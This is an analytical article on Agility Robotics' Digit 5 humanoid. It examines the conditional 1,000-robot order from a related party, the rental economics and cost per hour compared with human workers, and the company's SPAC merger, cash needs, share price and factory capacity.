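US accounting rules normally treat equity that a company gives to a customer as a cut in the price. If a company charges $100 for a service and gives the customer $5 worth of its shares, it reports $95 of revenue. Without this rule, a company could inflate its sales by paying customers in shares. The main exception is equity given in exchange for something separate, such as parts or engineering work that the customer supplies. The company then records the equity as the cost of what it bought.

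Agility follows the normal rule. According to Sankar, the company deducts the value of customer warrants from the contract price, and so from its net sales, when the warrants vest. Agility will therefore report less revenue per robot than it charges. Warrants worth $5.2 million would reduce total revenue at list prices from $306 million to about $301 million, and warrants worth $52 million would reduce it to about $254 million. The rules generally fix the warrants' value on the date the company grants them, so a later rise in the share price would not increase the deduction.

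However, Agility said in the S-4 that it was "still evaluating the accounting for this transaction". 智东西 says the customer is doing the evaluating, but the English sentence it quotes refers to "The Company", which in this filing means Agility. The statement is compatible with the policy, because Agility may know that it has to deduct the warrants but not yet have worked out how much they are worth, or whether the customer is giving it anything separate in return. 钛媒体 adds that the final transaction price was also unconfirmed.

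### Between a conditional order and a framework agreement

Companies use the word "order" for arrangements that bind the buyer to very different degrees:

| Arrangement | What it commits the buyer to |
|---|---|
| Firm purchase order | Paying for a stated number of robots when the seller delivers them |
| Conditional order | Paying for them if they pass agreed tests |
| Framework agreement | Following agreed terms if it places orders later, often with no minimum |
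| Letter of intent | Usually nothing beyond continuing to negotiate |

Agility's accounts contain a small example of a firm order. An unnamed investor agreed to buy five robots for $1.05 million and paid a deposit of $367,500 (35%) in 2024, according to Sankar. A deposit that large is strong evidence that the investor meant to take the robots. Agility recognised nearly all of the price as revenue in 2025.

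The 1,000-robot contract is harder to classify. It looks like a conditional order because Agility describes a signed three-year contract with tests the robot has to pass. But if the companies haven't agreed on some of the throughput targets, it is more like a framework agreement, because the customer could hold back a batch by insisting on a high target.

The most important unknown is whether the customer must take a batch once Digit 5 has passed the test. If so, the contract is a conditional order, and Agility's main risk is technical. If the customer can still decline, the contract is closer to a series of options, and Agility also has to persuade the customer again for each batch. 钛媒体 describes it as a series of options, with the customer buying a right that it can exercise batch by batch. That is a commentator's interpretation, and the contract might penalize the customer for declining.

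Scott Stevens, founder of the investment firm Grays Peak Capital, said in ION Analytics' *Agility Robotics tests public desire for humanoids* that robotics order figures are not always based on signed contracts and that most customers can cancel at any time. His first objection doesn't fit this order well, since Agility reports a contract. The second could apply, because it is not public whether the customer can cancel.

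Stevens also asked how a contract can be binding when the robot has not shipped. Contracts for unfinished products can bind both sides. Airlines, for example, sign firm orders for aircraft that have not flown, usually with deposits, and the maker may owe compensation if it delivers late. A deposit on the 1,000 robots, or a cancellation fee, would resolve much of his doubt.

The $300 million should not be read as accounting backlog, which is the revenue a company has yet to earn from contracts it has already signed. Under US rules, the formal measure generally excludes robots that a customer may still choose not to order. It includes payments that depend on performance only if the company is unlikely to have to reverse them later. GeekWire also quotes Agility's caution that the $300 million "is not a measure of current period revenue".

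### Agility's wording and the fine print

Agility has described the same contract in different ways since June:

| Date in 2026 | How Agility described the $300 million |
|---|---|
| June, merger announcement | "Committed" multi-year orders |
| Merger filings, according to ION Analytics | Booked multi-year revenue |
| September, Digit 5 launch | Multi-year orders |
| November, after the stock market listing | Multi-year orders, still with "committed" in the version that Nexithon Technologies quotes |
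| Footnote in the merger filings | Potential value that depends on milestones, features or specifications |

Most readers would take "committed" to mean that the customer has promised to pay, which is true only for robots that meet the conditions. The word is defensible if it means that the two companies have signed a contract. "Booked" is more misleading because it suggests that the sale is complete. "Contracted, subject to conditions" would have been accurate.

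Agility disclosed the conditions in its filings, but anyone who saw only the launch announcement had less reason to look for them. By November, some news reports included the conditions. Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026) described the $300 million as potential revenue spread over several years, while the summary above EconoTimes' *Agility Robotics Starts Nasdaq Trading After $465 Million Raise* (2026) gave the figure without the conditions.

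The footnote dates the figure of "more than $300 million" to May 2026, four months before Digit 5 was unveiled, so the orders cannot be a response to the unveiling. Agility has not changed the figure since, which suggests that it had won no second order of similar size by November.

In June, Agility said it would use some of the money from the merger to "fulfill existing customer orders", according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*. Under RaaS, a large order increases the company's need for cash before it increases revenue.

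### How staged release protects both sides

钛媒体 offers the best defence of the contract. If Agility had promised 1,000 robots unconditionally and Digit 5 then missed the required throughput, the company could have faced breach-of-contract claims, refunds and damage to its reputation. With staged release, a failed test means that Agility delivers fewer robots and its revenue grows more slowly.

It also limits how much Agility has to build in advance. The parts for one Digit 5 will cost about $150,000 at launch, so a batch of 200 would tie up about $30 million, compared with $150 million for all 1,000. If the first batch reveals a weak joint or a battery problem, Agility can fix it in the next batch instead of repairing the whole fleet.

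The customer benefits even more clearly. One thousand robots cost $102 million a year at the list price, and GXO had not earned a return on humanoids by August 2026, so a buyer has good reason to insist on proof before paying that much.

The protection is incomplete because throughput is only one part of a robot's usefulness. Digit 5 could reach its target in a week of testing and still need help from a person several times a day. Sankar points out that after deployment, the monthly fee is the same whether the customer runs the robot for one shift or three. The customer is well protected only if the milestones also cover reliability or if it can return robots that stop performing.

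### Why a related party is weaker evidence of demand

Under accounting rules, a company's related parties include its directors, owners of more than 10% of its voting shares and others who can significantly influence its decisions. A small investor would not normally qualify, so the customer probably has a substantial connection to Agility, though this could be a board seat rather than a large shareholding.

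The buyer's identity is still a matter of speculation. ION Analytics lists Amazon, Foxconn, NVIDIA and SoftBank among Agility's investors, and 钛媒体 calls Foxconn a potential customer and manufacturer. Amazon and Foxconn have enough warehouses or factories to use 1,000 robots, but neither has been publicly confirmed as the buyer. An investment alone also doesn't make a company a related party.

An independent buyer gains from an order only if the robots are useful, but a related party may also gain if the order makes Agility look more valuable. For example, if the customer owned 10% of Agility at the merger's $2.5 billion valuation and a large order raised that valuation by 5%, its stake would gain $12.5 million on paper. Signing would cost the customer little if it owed nothing until Digit 5 passed the first test. There is no evidence that the customer reasoned this way, but the incentive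 makes its order weaker evidence that the robots are useful than an independent buyer's order would be.

This existing connection probably matters more than the warrants. If each warrant buys one listed share, together they are worth a few million dollars, too little to justify renting robots for $306 million. They would be a serious incentive only if each warrant bought many shares at a low exercise price.

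The connection could also make a passed test less convincing. The two companies agree on the throughput targets between themselves, so a friendly customer could accept a low target to help Agility report progress. Publishing the targets would largely solve this problem, since other warehouse operators could compare them with their own workers' output.

An order from a related party may still reflect real demand. A related party may know Digit's faults better than any outsider, so its plan for 1,000 robots could be well informed. Industrial companies also often invest in a supplier because they want its product. And the financial incentive weakens once the robots arrive, because the customer then has to pay about $102,000 a year for each. A few hundred robots in daily paid use would be strong evidence of demand, even if the customer were a related party.

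Even before this order, related parties accounted for about 64% of Agility's 2025 revenue, including the sale of the five robots to the unnamed investor. Such reliance is common in young companies whose investors are also their first customers, but it leaves demand from independent buyers largely unproven.

### A similar plan for Apptronik's robot

GXO's plan with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids is the closest comparison. In *GXO Doubles Down On Humanoids*, Koetsier (2026) reported the plan on 12 November, a week after Agility's shares began trading.

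| | Agility's order | GXO and Apptronik |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | About 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| Period | About four years | Four years |
| Payment | RaaS | RaaS |
| Document | Contract | Letter of intent |
| Conditions | Use cases at agreed throughput, plus features or specifications | Productivity, safety and operating targets |
| Buyer | Unnamed related party | GXO |

The two deals are nearly the same in size and structure. Both buyers made their purchases conditional on the robots' performance, apparently because even a company willing to plan for 1,000 humanoids would not commit to taking them before seeing them work.

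Agility's deal appears firmer, because a contract normally binds the buyer more than a letter of intent does. That advantage depends on whether Agility's customer has to accept every batch that passes its test. If the customer can decline, both makers are in much the same position and will have to win orders with each deployment to reach 1,000 robots.

GXO's letter is still better evidence of outside interest in humanoids. GXO is a named company that answers to its own shareholders, and it can compare Apollo with Digit and other robots it has tried. GXO and Apptronik have evaluated Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's test site, according to Nexithon Technologies. The number of tasks suggests that GXO has considered jobs other than moving totes, though it doesn't show how well the robot performed.

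## What one robot earns and costs

Agility expects to take in about $535,000 from renting out one Digit 5 for five years, and to spend about $240,000 on building, installing and servicing it. A customer who runs the robot 20 hours a day would pay about $14 in rent per hour of work, less than half of what Agility says a worker costs. Agility's profit depends on someone renting the robot for all five years. How much the customer saves depends on how much work Digit does in an hour, which Agility has not published for any customer's site.

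### Renting and buying

Agility set out two ways to pay in its S-4. Crowe reports the prices and Sankar adds Agility's costs, which are the same in both cases:

| | Renting (RaaS) | Buying |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | none | $200,000 |
| Deployment fee | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Recurring fee, including software and maintenance | $8,500 a month | $36,000 a year |
| **Agility's revenue over five years** | **$535,000** | **$400,000** |
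| Parts | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Delivery and installation | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Servicing at $15,000 a year | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| **Agility's costs over five years** | **$240,000** | **$240,000** |
| Left over | $295,000 | $160,000 |

Michael Beer, Agility's chief financial officer, gave the same rent, deployment fee and costs at the investor day on 6 October, according to 钛媒体. The figures are illustrative, and Agility warns that actual contracts, prices, timing and use could differ.

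In the one real sale, the investor who bought five robots paid $210,000 each, slightly more than the $200,000 purchase price assumed in the model. But these must have been earlier Digits, and an investor may be willing to pay more than an ordinary customer.

The rent is harder to check because Agility's accounts don't list it separately. Sankar found that the company's 2025 rental income is part of a $213,349 total that also includes training, software support and customer pilots. At $8,500 a month, that total equals about 25 months' rent for one robot. Agility had robots at several sites that year, so the earlier Digits probably rented for much less than $8,500 or spent much of the year in pilots.

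Renting is cheaper for the customer for just under three years. A buyer pays $195,000 more at the start but $5,500 less each month after that, so the total costs are equal after about 35 months. Over five years, renting costs $135,000 more, which is equivalent to borrowing the $195,000 at about 23% interest a year. That rate is high, but a customer who rents can return the robot if it disappoints or a better one comes out.

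### Is the margin 55% or 50%?

The margin is the share of revenue left after costs:

($535,000 − $240,000) ÷ $535,000 = 55%

Beer put the margin on a rented robot at about 50%, a figure that 钛媒体's *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”* also reports. The margin on a robot sold outright is 40%.

Most of the gap is probably due to rounding. Beer put five-year revenue at about $500,000, which gives a margin of 52% after costs of $240,000. A margin of exactly 50% would require revenue of $480,000, which is what Agility would collect if the robot went unrented for about six and a half of the 60 months. It is sensible to allow for some idle time, though Beer may not have had that in mind.

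Both percentages describe only the product. 智东西 notes that Agility's formula excludes research, sales and administration. The cost list also has no separate item for assembly labour. If assembly added $20,000, the margin would fall from 55% to 51%.

Agility's 2025 accounts look very different from the model, with a cost of sales of $4.47 million, about two and a half times revenue. At $210,000 each, robot sales of $1.55 million would be about seven robots, which puts the cost of sales at roughly $640,000 per robot sold. This overstates what a Digit costs to make, because the total includes factory overheads and the upkeep of rented robots. Parts were evidently a small share of the cost of sales in 2025, though overheads per robot should fall as output grows.

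### What the 18-month payback leaves out

Agility says it recovers the cost of a rented robot in about a year and a half. According to 智东西, the S-4 defines this as the time until revenue exceeds the cost of the parts:

$150,000 ÷ $8,500 a month = 17.6 months

The definition leaves out the $1,250 a month that Agility spends on servicing. Sankar subtracts it and gets about 21 months. Including the deployment fee and installation cost as well brings the figure back to about 19 months, so these omissions don't change much.

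The larger omissions are company overheads and the cost of financing each robot until its rent covers the parts. Selling a robot outright avoids the financing cost because the customer's $200,000 pays for the parts immediately. Agility earns almost twice as much from a rented robot but waits much longer for the money.

The 18-month payback period is also a poor measure of how profitable the robot will be. By then Agility has roughly recovered the cost of the parts, and nearly all of its $295,000 comes in the following three and a half years.

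### If the customer leaves after three years

Agility's financial model is based on each robot earning money for five years, but its one large order is a three-year contract. If the customer returns a robot after three years and nobody else rents it, Agility takes in $331,000 and spends $210,000 on that robot. It keeps $121,000, a 37% margin, instead of the $295,000 it would keep over five years.

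Years four and five matter so much because Agility has already paid for the robot. They add $204,000 in rent and only $30,000 in servicing, and so provide 59% of the five-year surplus. Between full renewal and none, there are several less extreme possibilities:

| What happens after year three | Revenue | Costs | Left over | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer renews at the same rent | $535,000 | $240,000 | $295,000 | 55% |
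| A new customer rents the robot after six idle months | $509,000 | $255,000 | $254,000 | 50% |
| The customer renews at half the rent | $433,000 | $240,000 | $193,000 | 45% |
| Nobody rents it again | $331,000 | $210,000 | $121,000 | 37% |

The second row assumes that Agility charges the new customer a deployment fee and pays for installation again, but spends nothing on refurbishment.

Customers seem quite likely to renew at a lower rent. If Agility's cost forecasts hold, new robots will cost half as much to build by the time a Digit 5 is three years old, so a customer could reasonably ask for a newer robot or a discount.

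The robot also has to last five years, which at 20 hours a day is 36,500 hours, more than half of the 65,000 hours that Agility reports for all its earlier Digits combined. The $15,000 a year for servicing comes to about $2 per hour of work and has to cover software, repairs and any new batteries. If servicing cost twice as much, the five-year margin would drop to 41%.

Sankar found a hint that earlier robots did not last five years. In 2025 Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its property and equipment, which consists mainly of robots at customers' sites and was valued at $15.9 million at the end of the year. Agility did not specify what it wrote off. Sankar thinks it was older Digits retired before the end of a five-year life, which is plausible because Digit 5 is about to replace them. In that case the robots became outdated rather than worn out, but Agility still loses the rent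 they would have earned.

A customer who runs the robot for 20 hours a day gets about three and a half times as much work from it as one who runs it for one shift each weekday, for the same $8,500. Agility pays for the extra wear. But the customer running one shift is more likely to decide that the robot is too expensive and return it.

### Why Digit 5 costs more to build than Digit 4

The parts for a Digit 5 cost about $150,000, according to 钛媒体, which is $25,000 more than those for a Digit 4. 钛媒体 attributes the increase to the extra sensors and safety computers, which also made the robot bigger and heavier. When a customer rents the robot, Agility pays for that hardware and the customer doesn't have to build a workcell. Spread over five years, $25,000 is about $417 a month, or 5% of the rent. That is a reasonable price if the robot really can work without a workcell's walls.

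Agility expects the cost to fall steeply as it builds more. Applying its formula to the lower costs gives margins close to the ones Beer presented:

| Robots built per year | Parts per robot | Margin, recomputed | Margin, according to Beer | Months of rent to cover the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | $150,000 | 55% | about 50% | 17.6 |
| 1,000 | $75,000 | 69% | about 70% | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | 78% | about 75% | 3.5 |

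Beer gave three causes: a redesign of Agility's cycloidal actuators, which make up about a quarter of the parts cost; partnerships with suppliers of standard components; and volume discounts, which he expects to cut costs by about 20%.

None of those causes comes close to halving the cost alone, so even reaching $75,000 would take large savings from them combined. Suppose the redesign halves the cost of the actuators. That saves about $19,000 and leaves $131,000. If discounts then take 20% off everything, the parts still cost $105,000, and deals on standard components have to save another $30,000. This is possible, since suppliers make many of the parts in today's robot in small batches.

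The step to $30,000 is more ambitious. It requires costs to fall by about 24% each time annual output doubles. Solar panels became roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total number ever made. Humanoids are at an earlier stage, when savings are easier to find, but they contain motors, gearboxes and batteries that other industries have been making cheaper for decades.

Agility's own schedule suggests that it may not build 10,000 robots in a year until the mid-2030s or later, even if everything goes to plan. The schedule, in its S-4, shows about 800 Digit 5s at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. Going from 800 to 7,000 in three years means building about 2,000 a year, enough for the $75,000 target. If robots last five years, having 25,000 at work in 2035 requires building an average of only about 5,000 a year.

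The higher margins also assume that the rent stays at $8,500 a month. If parts fell to $75,000 and competition forced Agility to accept a 50% margin, it could charge about $5,100, which would save customers a lot of money but leave Agility's profits below its forecasts.

### What an hour of work costs the customer

Hurst told Ars Technica that Agility wants to charge "an amount comparable to the cost of human labor", according to Radar Digital. Agility estimates that a worker costs about $30.50 an hour, including wages, taxes and benefits. At that rate, a full-time worker costs about $63,000 a year, so renting one Digit 5 costs as much as employing 1.6 workers.

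A worker covers one shift, however, and Digit 5 could in theory cover almost three. At 20 hours a day, every day of the year, the robot works 7,300 hours:

$102,000 ÷ 7,300 hours = $13.97 an hour

This is 46% of $30.50, so the robot breaks even if it does 46% as much work per hour as a worker. If it does less, each tote costs more to handle than it would with a worker, even though each hour costs less.

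Few buildings run 20 hours a day all year, and the threshold rises quickly as the hours fall:

| Hours a day | Rent per hour, seven days a week | Output needed, compared with a worker | Rent per hour, five days a week | Output needed, compared with a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $13.97 | 46% | $19.62 | 64% |
| 16 | $17.47 | 57% | $24.52 | 80% |
| 8 | $34.93 | 115% | $49.04 | 161% |

To justify its rent on a single shift, Digit 5 would have to work faster than a person, and much faster if it worked only on weekdays. In practice, it suits sites that run at least two shifts. A warehouse that closes in the evening would benefit little from the battery's ceiling of nearly 22 hours.

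The thresholds also depend on what a worker costs. Sankar estimates $24 to $28 an hour, based on the median US wage for people who move materials by hand, $18.38 in May 2025, plus benefits or an agency's markup. At $26 instead of Agility's $30.50, the 46% threshold rises to 54%, and the threshold for two weekday shifts rises from 80% of a worker's output to 94%. Sankar concludes that the robot matches a worker's cost at 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts, but this assumes that it works as fast as a person. Agility's figure may still be right for night shifts or places where workers are scarce, which are the jobs the company is targeting.

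Buying the robot reduces the output it needs to break even. An owner pays $400,000 over five years, or $10.96 an hour at 20 hours a day, so the robot needs only 36% of a worker's output. But the owner takes the risk that the robot wears out or becomes outdated.

### The costs missing from the $14

The $14 covers only the rent, which the customer owes even when the robot is stopped. The customer also pays the deployment fee, and probably has to pay for staff to watch the robots and clear faults, and for changes to its software, conveyors or layout.

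Agility has not given figures for most of these costs, so the next table uses assumptions. Each row adds one cost to those above it, for a robot scheduled to work 20 hours a day, every day:

| Cost included | Cost per working hour | Output needed, compared with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Rent only | $13.97 | 46% |
| Deployment fee, spread over three years | $15.11 | 50% |
| One supervisor for every ten robots | $18.16 | 60% |
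| Two hours a day lost to faults and waiting | $20.18 | 66% |
| $50,000 per robot for changes to the site, spread over three years | $22.72 | 75% |

Supervision is the cost most likely to determine whether the robot pays for itself. With one supervisor for every three robots instead of every ten, supervision would cost about $10 per robot-hour, and the last row would rise to about 100%. A three-robot pilot can easily need that much supervision, which helps explain why small pilots lose money.

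Employers also pay for workers' breaks and for recruiting and training replacements when workers leave. A fair comparison would measure a worker's output per paid hour and include the cost of turnover. These adjustments would lower the threshold for the robot, though probably by less than supervision and downtime raise it at a small site.

### How fast does Digit work?

To complete the calculation, a customer also needs to know how much work Digit does per hour in normal use. 钛媒体 wrote in November 2026 that no company had disclosed how many totes one robot moves in an hour. Digit moved 66 totes in the 2025 demonstration, but there is no rate from a customer's site.

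If Digit kept up its demonstration speed of 66 totes an hour for 20 hours a day, its rent per tote would be lower than the cost of a worker who moved fewer than 144 an hour. If it ran for only one shift each weekday, a worker who moved more than 41 an hour would be cheaper. 钛媒体 estimates that a skilled worker handles dozens of items an hour in similar work, so Digit could be much cheaper than the worker in the first case and might well be more expensive in the second.

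钛媒体 gets a much worse result using GXO's average of about 196 totes a day. It estimates that Digit's hourly output is between a fifteenth and a fifth of a worker's, so the same work would cost 2.3 to 6.9 times as much. The arithmetic is correct, but the robots may have spent much of the day waiting for totes.

Renting a Digit 5 would also be expensive if it worked too few hours. 钛媒体 estimates that existing Digits work about 15% of the hours in a year, based on Agility's 65,000 hours and a guess at the number of robots. At that rate, the rent for a Digit 5 would be very roughly $78 per hour of work, more than two and a half times Agility's figure for the hourly cost of a worker.

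Diez claims that Agility can already do hard-to-staff jobs for less than the full cost of employing a person. His best example is at Schaeffler's factory in South Carolina, where a Digit loads machine parts into an industrial washer. Ticong reports that he said the robot can deliver parts faster than the washer can process them.

If so, the washer limits output, and a faster human loader would get no more parts washed. Digit's output at that station is then 100% of a worker's, well above the threshold for two or three shifts. The comparison is less favourable to Digit if the worker would use the waiting time for another job, such as inspecting parts or loading a second machine.

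Machine loading may therefore suit Digit 5 better than moving totes, where a quick worker can outpace the robot. It is also easier to check, because the customer already knows how many parts the washer can handle in a shift. For other jobs, Ticong advises buyers to ask for the robot's throughput on the specific task and its downtime, then account for charging and the help it needs from people.

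## The money, the factory and the delivery dates

Agility has to build and pay for about 1,000 robots before its one large order can bring in the full $300 million. Its merger with Churchill Capital Corp XI raised about $465 million before expenses, roughly $155 million less than the two companies first expected. The money raised should cover the parts for the whole order. But Agility's operations used about $14 million a month in the first half of 2026, so a late launch would be expensive.

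### Agility's accounts before the merger

Agility's revenue in 2025 was $1.78 million, including $1.13 million from related parties. Other buyers paid $650,100, about the price of three robots, according to TMTPost. Crowe puts the 2025 operating loss at about $140 million.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.78 million | $0.17 million |
| Net loss | $138 million | about $362 million |
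| Cash used in operations | $99.8 million | $86.2 million |

Half-year revenue fell about 72% from a year earlier, according to *美国版宇树，亏麻了* (易, 2026). Most of the 2025 revenue came from selling a few robots outright, so one missing sale can cause a fall like that. However, there is little sign that rental income is growing. At the list price of $8,500 a month, three or four rented robots would bring in $174,000 in six months.

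Agility's $362 million loss includes large payments in shares, which used no cash, so the cash used in operations is a better guide to how long the company can last. That also rose, to an annual rate of about $172 million, although some of it may be one-off merger costs.

Sankar found that Agility had $103.0 million in cash at the end of 2025. If the company raised no other money in the next six months, subtracting the $86.2 million leaves about $17 million at the end of June, enough for little more than one month's spending.

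This explains the going-concern warning in the S-4. A going concern is a business that can expect to keep paying its bills. US rules require managers to judge whether their company can do so for the year after they issue the accounts. Agility's managers wrote that existing cash "will not be sufficient to fund operations and satisfy obligations" for that year. In such a case, an auditor normally adds its own warning to the accounts.

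At the 2025 rate of spending, $103.0 million would have lasted just over a year. But the test covers the year after the accounts come out, which is months after they close, and spending had risen by then. Managers also can't normally count money from a merger that shareholders could still reject, so the warning described Agility without the merger. The money that arrived in November removed the immediate danger.

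### How the merger raised $465 million

Churchill XI, a special-purpose acquisition company (SPAC), had sold shares to investors and put the cash in a trust for the private company it would merge with.

The two companies announced the merger on 24 June 2026. It valued Agility at $2.5 billion, about 1,400 times its 2025 revenue. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, describes this as a "pre-money" value, meaning one that excludes the new cash.

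| Source of cash | Expected in June | Raised by November |
|---|---|---|
| Churchill XI's trust | about $420 million | $164 million |
| Share sale led by Foxconn | $200 million | $201 million |
| Funding round in July | none | $100 million |
| **Total before expenses** | **more than $620 million** | **about $465 million** |

The trust fell short because SPAC shareholders can take their money back before a merger closes. Holders of about 25.5 million shares did so, at roughly $10.29 each, according to secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics closes SPAC merger at $2.5B equity value* (2026), an automated summary of the closing documents. They withdrew $261.8 million, or 61% of the trust.

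More than 84% of the votes cast on 2 November were for the merger (Turoczy, 2026, *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026*). Agility called this "overwhelming support", but shareholders could vote for the deal and still withdraw their cash, so the withdrawals are better evidence of what they thought the shares were worth. But many SPAC investors withdraw regardless of the merger partner, because they bought the shares as a safe place to keep money.

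Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, was the lead investor in a private sale of 20.1 million new shares at $10 each. Existing Agility shareholders and new institutional investors also bought shares. Because these buyers had committed to a fixed price, the withdrawals from the trust did not reduce the amount this sale raised.

The July round used SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), in which investors pay at once and receive shares later. The $100 million converted into about 12.96 million shares when the merger closed, or $7.72 a share, 25% below the $10.29 at which the merger valued Agility's shares. Such discounts are common, and by July Agility may have had little choice but to offer one. Without this round, the merger would have closed with $365 million, about 41% less than planned.

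In the merger, each old Agility share became 9.202 listed shares. If the 453,000 warrants that Agility promised its large customer were for old shares, they now cover about 4.2 million listed shares. At the 18 November share price of $6.94, the warrants would be worth at most $29 million, even if the customer had already earned all of them and could exercise them for almost nothing.

### The share price since the listing

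The merger closed on 4 November and Agility's shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. They fell as low as $8.40 before closing at $11.51, 易 reports. By the afternoon of 18 November they had fallen to $6.94, according to FinancialContent's *Agility Robotics, Inc*.

| Investors | Price per share | Paper loss at $6.94 |
|---|---|---|
| July funding round | $7.72 | 10% |
| Share sale led by Foxconn | $10.00 | 31% |
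| Buyers at the first day's close | $11.51 | 40% |

The shareholders who took $10.29 in cash did better than all of these groups.

The company's roughly 242 million shares were worth about $1.7 billion at $6.94 each, compared with $2.8 billion at the first day's close. Both values are based on trading in a small fraction of those shares. The withdrawals left only about 16 million of Churchill XI's publicly held shares, less than 7% of the company's total, and most of the company's other shares probably could not be traded yet. On the first day, 5.65 million shares changed hands. With so few shares available, a few large sellers can move the price sharply.

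Agility's earlier shareholders received about 191.8 million shares, which they can't sell for 180 days, or until about 3 May 2027. The restriction ends sooner if the share price averages more than $12 for 15 days. On the current schedule, these shareholders will be free to sell just as the first customers are trying Digit 5. Bad news from those customers could therefore lower the share price more than it would today.

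finanzen.net's *Agility Robotics* (2026) reported on 24 November that analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen thought the shares could rise by about 160%. If they measured that from a price near $7, their target is about $18. At the listing, the latest accounts covered only the first half of 2026, so neither the bank nor the sellers had any results from Digit 5.

Two publicly listed Chinese humanoid makers have far more revenue than Agility. In the first half of 2026, UBTech had revenue of 1.27 billion yuan (about $188 million) and a loss of 339 million yuan, while Unitree had revenue of 1.15 billion yuan (about $171 million) and a profit of 274 million yuan. Unitree is a poor guide to Agility's market because research and education brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first three quarters of 2025, and industrial uses only 9%. UBTech is a closer comparison because it concentrates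 on industrial customers. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

The low share price makes it more expensive for Agility to raise money. To raise $150 million at $10 a share, it would have to issue 15 million shares. At $6.94 it would have to issue 21.6 million, equal to about 9% of its current shares. Investors also hold listed warrants to buy shares from the company at $11.50, but they have no reason to use them while the market price is lower.

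### What 1,000 rented robots cost before they pay

At $150,000 each, the parts for 1,000 rented Digit 5s would take $150 million, about a third of the $465 million. But Agility received $100 million of the total in July and had probably spent part of it by the time the merger closed. Assuming that spending continued at the pace of the first half of the year, its cash looked roughly like this:

| | Millions of dollars |
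|---|---|
| Cash at the end of 2025 | 103 |
| Used from January to June 2026 | −86 |
| July funding round | +100 |
| Used from July to October | −57 |
| Trust and share sale in November | +365 |
| **Cash after the merger, before its expenses** | **425** |

If Agility spends $14.4 million a month, $425 million would last about two and a half years. Spending another $150 million on parts would shorten that to about 19 months, until the middle of 2028. Neither estimate includes rental income, which would make the money last longer, or merger expenses, which would use it up sooner. The second estimate may also count the cost of some robots twice, because the monthly spending already includes building some.

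Agility plans to spend only about $8 million on equipment and buildings (capital expenditure) from 2026 through 2028. Sankar warns that this figure is not the cost of the fleet. Agility records a new robot as inventory and moves it to property and equipment once a customer has it, so the cost of building robots appears in the cash used in operations. Inventory accounted for $11.4 million of that cash in 2025.

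Rent from the first robots helps cover the cost of building the later ones. Suppose Agility deploys the 1,000 robots evenly over 12 months. After subtracting the customer's deployment fee, each robot costs Agility $140,000 to build and install, then brings in $7,250 a month after servicing costs. By the end of the year, Agility would have spent $140 million and collected about $40 million, leaving it about $100 million short. It would recover that money a little over two years after the first delivery.

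The order alone would not make Agility self-supporting, though. With all 1,000 robots at work, the company would collect about $87 million a year after servicing, half of the cash its operations now use. It needs far more robots in service or much lower spending, and it would need more money first to build more robots. Under Agility's schedule, about 7,000 would be at work in 2030. Even if parts cost only $75,000 per robot, as Agility hopes, the parts for 7,000 robots would cost $525 million, more than the merger raised.

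### Borrowing against the fleet

Agility could borrow part of the cost, using the robots as collateral, and repay the loan from the rent. Equipment lenders already finance other hardware this way. But Agility had no such loan when it filed the S-4, and Sankar found no mention of equipment financing in the document.

Sankar works through an example in which a lender pays 80% of the cost of the parts at 12% interest. Both figures are his assumptions. Agility would then need only $30 million of its own money for the parts of 1,000 robots instead of $150 million. Each robot would carry a loan of $120,000:

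| | Three-year loan | Five-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | $8,500 | $8,500 |
| Loan payment | $3,986 | $2,669 |
| Servicing | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| **Left for Agility each month** | **$3,264** | **$4,581** |
| Still owed after three years | nothing | about $57,000 |

The five-year loan leaves Agility more cash each month but is riskier, because the order lasts only three years. If the customer then returned all 1,000 robots and nobody else rented them, Agility would still owe about $57 million. The three-year loan avoids this risk but costs about $23,500 in interest per robot. If the customer left after three years, that interest would reduce Agility's surplus on each robot from $121,000 to about $97,500. That seems a reasonable cost for freeing $120 million for other uses.

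Getting the loan may be harder than repaying it. A bank can sell a repossessed forklift, but there is hardly any market for used humanoids. Digit also depends on Agility for software and maintenance, so a repossessed robot would be of little use if Agility failed.

Agility's contracts are another obstacle to borrowing. Agility treats them as a service, in which the customer pays for a working Digit rather than leasing a particular robot. The payments depend on Agility keeping the robots running, so they are weaker security for a loan than payments under a typical equipment lease, which the customer has to make almost whatever happens. Sankar thinks Agility may have to change its contracts before it can borrow against them on a large scale.

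He expects the merger money to come first and a loan to follow once the company's finances look healthier. A lender would probably also want to see Digit 5 work at a customer's site for some months. Agility may therefore have to pay for the first few hundred robots itself, which cost the most to build and carry the most risk.

### The factory in Salem

Agility plans to build Digit 5 at RoboFab, its factory in Salem, Oregon. The building covers 70,000 square feet (about 6,500 square metres), and Agility designed it to produce up to 10,000 robots a year, or about 40 every working day. As of late November 2026, the company had built about ten Digit 5s.

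Output of the earlier model was also small. Sankar estimates that Agility moved about $10 million worth of robots from inventory to customers' sites in 2025. If each cost $200,000 to build, that would be about 50 robots. With the seven or so that Agility sold, the total for the year would be fewer than 60, or about 0.6% of the factory's planned capacity.

The 10,000 figure probably refers to the factory's potential capacity rather than what Agility could produce today. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* that the company will use some of the merger money to add manufacturing capacity, which it would hardly need if the factory were ready for 10,000 robots.

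Agility spent $3.9 million on property and equipment in 2024, the year it fitted out the factory, and $2.5 million in 2025. Its equipment budget of another $8 million over three years could pay for workbenches, test stands and tools for assembling robots by hand. That seems too little for a plant that makes thousands of gearboxes and motors a year, so the suppliers would have to pay for much of that machinery.

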